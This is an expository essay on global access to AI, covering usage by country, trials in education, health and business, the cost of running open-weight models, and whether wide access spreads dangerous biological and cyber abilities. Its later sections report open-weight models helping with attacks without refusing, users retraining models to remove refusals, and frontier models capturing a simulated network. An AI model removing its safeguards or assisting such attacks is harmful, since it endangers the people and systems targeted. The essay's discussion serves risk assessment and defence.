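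Anthropic's data give a better idea of how heavily people use AI, though only for its own model, Claude. Anthropic divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with average use scores 1. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports scores from June 2026 that range from 6.40 in Australia to 0.14 in Haiti, or about 46 to one. India uses more Claude than any country except the United States, but ranks 101st out of 116 per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). Nearly half of Claude tasks in India are in software, and four regions account for more than half of the country's use.

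Income seems to explain much of this. Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent more income per head tends to have 0.7 per cent more use per head, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times as much use per head. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the pattern does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world lives. Something other than money, such as language or the kinds of jobs people do, must matter a good deal there. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* notes that use is low in Malawi and Laos even after allowing for income and internet access, and suggests that AI works poorly in their main languages.

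Sources differ on whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. OpenAI's economists reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that ChatGPT's user numbers were growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a very low level. In January 2026 Anthropic found no evidence that countries with little Claude use were catching up or that the leaders were pulling away, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. The ChatGPT data is the better guide to ordinary people's use, because far more of them use ChatGPT than Claude.

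Cheaper AI will not help people who can't get online. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and digital skills. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse decades of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. The International Monetary Fund's *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025) used a model of the world economy to estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in rich countries as in the poorest. In the model, better access narrowed the gap but did not close it, partly because poor countries have fewer of the office jobs in which AI is most useful.

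### What trials in poorer countries have found

The most encouraging trial took place in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. For the World Bank's *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone, Federico Tiberti and colleagues randomly chose secondary school students to attend six weeks of after-school English sessions. The students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students who did not attend, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, was 0.31 standard deviations.

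The World Bank team equates this with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure depends as much on how little Nigerian students usually learn in a year as on the chatbot. The other students had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra hours with a teacher and a computer. Nobody yet knows how long the gain lasted. Girls gained most, as did students who were already doing well.

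The teacher's guidance may have been essential. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, some of whom used GPT-4 to practise mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not lower exam scores.

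That matters because much of the AI use in poorer countries is schoolwork. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in the countries with the lowest incomes. In Tunisia, which is not among the poorest, coursework accounted for 51.5 per cent of conversations in May 2026, compared with 16.5 per cent worldwide, according to THD's *La Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays pour l'utilisation de Claude*. Some of those students are learning, but others are probably having Claude do their homework.

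The largest study in health care is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and colleagues from Penda Health and OpenAI. It tested a tool based on GPT-4o in 15 of Penda's low-cost clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them when something looked wrong. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without it and recorded 39,849 visits. Independent doctors then read the notes from a sample of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

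The benefit to patients is less clear. When the researchers contacted them about a week later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. A difference that small could be due to chance. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so a much larger study might be needed to detect a benefit. The doctors were also grading notes, and the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. OpenAI helped to run the study of its own product, so an independent trial would provide stronger evidence.

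Clinicians also have to notice when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, reports a smaller trial in Pakistan in which some doctors saw AI advice with deliberate mistakes in half of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who saw correct advice, although all of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

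The evidence on income is weaker still. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues tested an AI adviser on WhatsApp in a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan small-business owners. On average the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked about much harder problems. Drago and Laine expect a similar pattern in general, and concede that tools that raise people's abilities may make the talented richer and everyone else relatively poorer.

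All these trials used models from 2023 or 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the benefits might now be larger. But a better model won't by itself make a student do her own homework or give a struggling shopkeeper more customers.

### Whether access gives people any power

Each of these trials used a model that an American company owned and could withdraw. The students in Benin City benefited from Copilot but had no control over its price, which topics were off limits or whether it would still be available the next year. A generous dominant state might offer the whole world chatbots on the same terms, so broad access is compatible with AI dominance if it means only that everyone has a subscription.

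Subscriptions also give people little bargaining power. Workers have bargaining power because employers lose their labor when they stop working, but a person who cancels a subscription costs the company perhaps $20 a month. And if everybody has the same AI, having it gives nobody an advantage, while a company that can run 10,000 copies will still be far ahead of a person who can run one.

An open-weight model is more secure, but it may not earn its owner anything. Suppose anyone can download a model that translates contracts. Competition will push the price of a translation down to roughly the cost of computing it, and most of the money will go to whoever owns the chips, as in Restrepo's model. People gain as customers because translation costs almost nothing, but a translator loses her income and can't replace it by owning a program that everyone else also owns.

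Drago and Laine answer that each person's AI would be different because it would draw on that person's taste and local knowledge. A plumber who has worked in the same town for 30 years knows things that no model has learned, but the plumber could record much of that knowledge, and so could a large company that sent robots into enough homes. Drago and Laine don't claim that their remedy would last forever. They also raise the possibility that rich companies would buy far more powerful AI, and say they know of no general argument about how much advantage extra intelligence gives.

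### The cost of running an open-weight model

Several of the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026 have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. One is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI published in January and anyone can download for free. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and in practice such a model needs rather more. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so running the model comfortably takes a server with eight of them.

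Suppose each chip rents for $3 an hour. The server then costs $24 an hour, or $210,240 a year. A person earning sub-Saharan Africa's average income of about $2,000 a year would have to spend 105 years' income to rent it for a year.

Hardly anyone needs a whole server, though, because one server can answer many people at once. If a server that costs $24 an hour produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at $3.33 per million. A 500-token answer then costs about a sixth of a cent.

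| What a person wants | Cost per year | Share of an income of $2,000 | Share of an income of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers a day | $12 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| An AI worker that writes 50 tokens a second, 8 hours a day | $1,752 | 88% | 1.9% |
| A server of one's own | $210,240 | 105 times | 2.3 times |

The higher income is roughly that of the United States. The speeds and prices are assumptions, and real costs would be higher for AI workers because they read much more text than they write. Each answer would also cost twice as much if the server sat idle half the time.

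Even so, better assumptions would not remove the large differences between the rows. People on low incomes can afford to ask an AI questions if somebody nearby runs the server and keeps it busy. An AI worker that earned money for its owner, as Drago and Laine imagine, would cost most Africans nearly everything they have and most Americans very little. It might pay for itself, but somebody would first have to lend most Africans the money to run it, and its work would have to sell for more than it cost to run, when millions of others could offer the same work.

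Sharing hardware also makes AI cheap, which works against private ownership. Drago and Laine hope for a powerful chip in every home one day, but they acknowledge that models are inexpensive to run because data centres pool many users' requests. Smaller models make private ownership a little easier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card caught up with earlier frontier models within about a year. But such a card had a list price of $2,000, a year's income for the average person in sub-Saharan Africa.

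### Public compute and national models

If people can't afford their own AI chips, a government could buy them for everyone. India has gone further with this than most developing countries. By late 2025 its public programme offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 AI chips, roughly one for every 38,000 Indians, at a subsidised price of 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour.

If all the chips were H200s, they would fill 4,750 servers. At the speeds assumed above, those servers could either give every Indian a 500-token answer every day or run 190,000 AI workers at a time, about one for every 7,500 people. A modest amount of public compute can therefore guarantee a whole country the use of AI, which would be valuable if a foreign supplier cut it off. But this access would not make the country's people important to the economy.

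India could keep these mostly American-designed chips but would need the US government's consent to replace them. Public compute also moves control from a foreign company to the national government, which is an improvement only where people can hold that government to account. A government like Orbán's could reserve the chips for its allies.

National models can serve people whom large companies neglect. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre published Apertus, a model trained on data in more than 1,000 languages. They also released the data and methods, so a government could check exactly what went into it. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and a government could run it on two of the chips in the example above. Apertus was far behind the frontier when it came out, and most countries have less money and fewer engineers than Switzerland.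 Many of them would do better to adapt a Chinese or American open-weight model to local languages than to build their own.

Either way, they would depend on somebody else continuing to publish models, and Chinese companies might stop if they took the lead. Countries would keep the old models, which would still be good enough to teach English or check a prescription but might be of little use against a state with much better ones.

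Groups of people could own compute together without a government, much as farmers share expensive machinery. Drago and Laine suggest better software for small groups that want to run their own clusters, and ways to train one model on computers in many places. They also mention confidential computing, which lets customers verify that the owner of a data centre cannot read their data, although the owner can still cut off their service.

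Another possibility is to give everyone a share of the profits from AI. Seger and colleagues describe the Windfall Clause, a voluntary but binding promise by an AI company to give away much of its profit in any year when that profit is enormous, such as 1 per cent of the world's output. That would now be more than $1 trillion, and no company has come close to earning that much in a year, so signing the clause today could cost a company little. But if a company did grow that large, it might be hard to make it keep its promise.

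Altman suggested in 2024 that people might one day receive a "universal basic compute", a share of an AI system's capacity that they could use, sell or give away. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or about one for every 400 people. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting out an equal share would earn each person a little over $40 a year before costs. Each person could use their share to ask an AI plenty of questions, but selling it would hardly change anyone's income.

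If Restrepo is right about where income will go, the same share could eventually be worth more than most people's wages. But most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Someone in Lagos who owned a four-hundredth of a chip in Texas would need an American court to enforce her claim if the American government ignored it.

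## Would wide access put dangerous abilities in too many hands?

If everyone can use AI close to the frontier, so can the few people who want to kill large numbers of strangers, most of whom have so far lacked the skill. Amodei points out that anyone able to make a biological weapon has usually trained for years and has a promising career to lose, so ability and motive rarely occur in the same person. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, could not produce a contagious disease. AI that guided an angry amateur step by step could give him an expert's ability without an expert's reasons to hold back.

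### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but somebody would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and nobody could have collected all the world's glass. Many cities would have been destroyed. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He thinks we were lucky that physics turned out this way.

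His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act, states cannot reliably solve their most serious common problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

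Bostrom considers the hypothesis open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on stronger government as the remedy.

### How many attacks to expect

Suppose N people have access to a dangerous ability. Each has a chance p of attempting an attack in a given year, and each attempt succeeds with chance s. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

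N × p × s

If attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−NpsT).

Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would commit an act of mass destruction whatever the punishment. If one in a million would, and each tried about once in ten years, p would be one in ten million. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Who has the ability | N | p | s | Attacks a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
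|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 63% |
| The same people, with better AI | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 | almost certain |
| The same people as in the top row, facing better defences | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 10% |
| A million specialists | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 10% |
| The same specialists, after vetting | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 1% |

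Because the three numbers are multiplied, a tenfold improvement in defence does as much good as a tenfold cut in the number of people with access. Cutting that number a thousandfold reduces the risk by less than a thousandfold, because the specialists who keep access are much more likely to succeed. Vetting therefore has to exclude dangerous people as well as reduce the total.

The acceptable risk depends on the damage each attack does. People can tolerate thousands of successful email frauds a day. But a rate of 0.001 a year is far too high for an attack that could kill a billion people, because it means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one over a century. The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but one spectacular attack might inspire others.

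Bostrom adds that reducing the number of would-be attackers may do less good than expected. If a technology leads to ten attacks a year and one is enough to devastate the world, halving the number of attackers still leaves about five attacks. Since nobody knows in advance how destructive a technology will be, he guesses that halving the number of attackers would cut the overall risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

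### What the biology trial found

Nobody can measure p or s for a real biological attack, but a trial can test whether AI makes beginners better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the best AI models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters.

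Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and they tended to get further through each task even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

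This evidence about the models of 2025 is reassuring but not very strong. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of those with it to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants worked on separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, so the trial doesn't show whether they could have obtained the materials and completed a whole project alone. It also doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with AI, or how much newer models help beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

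Results from written tests are more worrying. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that advanced models outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at solving laboratory problems. But a beginner asks a model worse questions than an expert does and is less likely to notice a wrong answer. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

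Amodei thinks the danger is closer than the trial suggests. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed AI perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. In January 2026 he thought models without safeguards might soon be able to guide someone with a science degree in another subject through the whole process. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic sets and applies that threshold itself, and a model below it may still give dangerous help. The finding about well-resourced groups is also weak evidence about amateurs.

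### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The evidence on hacking is more recent, because researchers can safely let AI attack a simulated network. In summer 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own machines. The best open-weight model then available, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The open-weight models AISI tested in 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

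Later results suggest that the gap has not closed further. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers examined in July whether Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But when models improve quickly, a large difference in scores can amount to a lag of only a few months. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months before.

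The most advanced models have become much better at cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber ability. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to pass this test until 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*.

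If open-weight models stayed six or seven months behind, anyone could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities in March or April 2027. AISI warns that its earlier measurements can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match such sudden improvements. The December test had no human defenders, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that AI could break into a well-guarded bank. None of these results measures how far open-weight models trail in biology.

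Safeguards matter less once a company has published a model's weights. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. When an open-weight model does refuse, users can often retrain it to comply, and its developer can't monitor them or withdraw their copies. Open-weight models also have benefits, according to AISI, such as letting users keep their data private.

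### Strengthening defences instead

Several writers accept that AI could help attackers but would rather strengthen defenses than limit access to AI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as better air filters, early detection of new diseases, faster vaccines and more secure software. This resembles Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin puts more weight on speeding up, partly because he distrusts whoever would be in charge of slowing down.

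In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin went beyond defence and suggested that the world might need to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if the danger became severe enough. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could disable only a rival's chips.

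In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and favor resilience, meaning a society that can absorb attacks and recover from them. Too many people will eventually be able to build powerful models, they argue, and relying on a few closely guarded ones creates single points of failure. A model also often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. An email that asks someone to log in may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and where the link leads, so email providers are better placed to stop a fraudulent email than the model used to write it.

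Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading closed models, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about keeping models contained. But they also claim that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which weakens the case for relying on defence. A hospital that takes ten years to replace its computers will be slow to install AI defences too, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out.

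Defence is also harder in some fields than in others. Amodei has some hope that defence can keep up with attack in cyberspace. But he thinks attack has the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccines or treatment for huge numbers of people. He supports many of the same defences as Buterin, but doesn't expect them to be enough soon. Even simple precautions are often missing, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a request they should have stopped.

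Amodei thinks the best objection to his own fears is that p may be tiny. A disease might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and making one would take months of patient work that most disturbed people couldn't manage. He considers this weak protection, since terrorists have spent years preparing attacks and only one attack has to succeed. No evidence can settle the matter, because nobody knows how many people would have tried such an attack if it had been easier.

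### The case for limiting spread

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat the most dangerous AI somewhat as they treat nuclear material. States would keep track of advanced chips, for example by having chips report their location, to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Companies would protect their trained models from theft, block malicious requests and check who their customers were. Even rival states would have reason to cooperate, because each could be a target.

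Nuclear controls work largely because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make. AI chips are also hard to make, but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them into China. A model is a file that can be copied, so once its developer publishes it, tracking chips is nearly the only control left. Chip tracking would not catch a small group that rented a single server under a false name.

Non-proliferation would need China's help, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. China may be willing to give some. In autumn 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Amodei is generally sceptical about international agreements on AI but thinks one on biological weapons might be possible, because dictators don't want a terrorist epidemic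 either.

Restrictions can be useful even if they only delay the spread of an ability. In the top row of the table, a billion people with a dangerous ability cause 0.1 successful attacks a year, so keeping it from them for six months prevents 0.05 on average. The delay achieves little beyond that unless defenders use it to prepare. If they make attacks ten times less likely to succeed by the end of the six months, they prevent another 0.09 in every later year.

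### The danger of the people with access

Limiting access also gives power to whoever keeps it, and the same formula applies to them. Suppose 100 officials and executives control AI that nobody else may use. Each has a one in 1,000 chance a year of trying to seize power with it, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That comes to 0.01 successful attempts a year, or about a 10 per cent chance of a successful attempt within ten years, the same as for a billion people facing good defences. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a much smaller group need not be safer if its members have far more power. Amodei, who wants strict controls on help with biological weapons, says we should probably worry substantially more about people misusing AI to seize power than about small groups using it for destruction.

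Bostrom thinks that if information about an easy means of mass destruction got out, only extremely effective policing could stop every attacker. The remedy he imagines is for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that watching the whole world, at $140 a person, would cost less than 1 per cent of its output a year. States that refused would endanger everyone, so some authority would have to overrule them. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory do this.

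The hypothesis can therefore become an argument for AI dominance, but only if such a technology is coming and milder measures can't stop it. Bostrom warns that the same system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. Citizens might also find the system very hard to dismantle, even if their government first used it lawfully.

How much power a restriction creates depends on what it covers. A company gains hardly any political influence by refusing to help anyone make a pathogen, but a government that reserves the best general-purpose AI for itself gains an advantage over everyone who opposes it. The worry about terrorism supports the first, narrower restriction much more than the second.

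### Who decides who gets access

Between publishing everything and locking everything up, developers have begun to try several compromises.

| Approach | What most people can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish models without the most dangerous knowledge | nearly everything, on their own machines | users may add the knowledge back |
| Block a few subjects, with exceptions for vetted users | nearly everything, on the company's machines | the company or its government can withdraw access |
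| Give defenders early access, then release the model | everything, some months later | defenders without early access are unprepared |

Moonshot tried removing dangerous knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in autumn 2026. It removed hacking data from the training material but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the change. It failed twice as often as that version but was still better at hacking than the model it replaced. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

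Developers can block dangerous subjects more effectively when they keep control of the model. Anthropic uses a separate system to detect and stop answers about biological weapons. Amodei says the system adds close to 5 per cent to the cost of running some models. A competitor could save that money by leaving it out, so he thinks governments may eventually have to require such measures. OpenAI blocks advanced hacking requests in the public version of GPT-6 Astra and lets only a small group of testers use its full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). A student who wants help with chemistry homework would hardly notice either restriction, but a vaccine researcher or a hospital's security team might.

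Early access suits cyber defence because programmers can often fix a flaw permanently once they know about it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. But defenders without early access lose that time and then face the same attacks. CNA reports that AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. A hospital in Nairobi is an easier target than any of these, and an American company is much less likely to give it early access.

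Companies understand their models best, but they also want to please customers and the government that regulates them. A government has more authority and can check criminal records, but it may favour its friends. When the US government withdrew Mythos in June, even Australia's security agencies had to wait for it. An international body would be fairer to outsiders, though probably slower, and the leading state would have to agree to follow its decisions.

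Vetting would be harder to abuse if the rules were public, refused applicants could appeal, and each country's own authorities could vouch for its hospitals and power companies. It could also build on existing checks. American researchers already need federal approval to work with the most dangerous pathogens, and a company could require the same approval before letting its AI help with that work. Scientists in countries without such a system would need another way to qualify.

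Computer security has no comparable licence, and one would make little sense because everyone who runs a computer needs to protect it. Restrictions on hacking ability should therefore be temporary and aim to give as many defenders as possible a head start. The case for restricting a few abilities for years is stronger in biology, where defences take longer and a single failure could kill millions.
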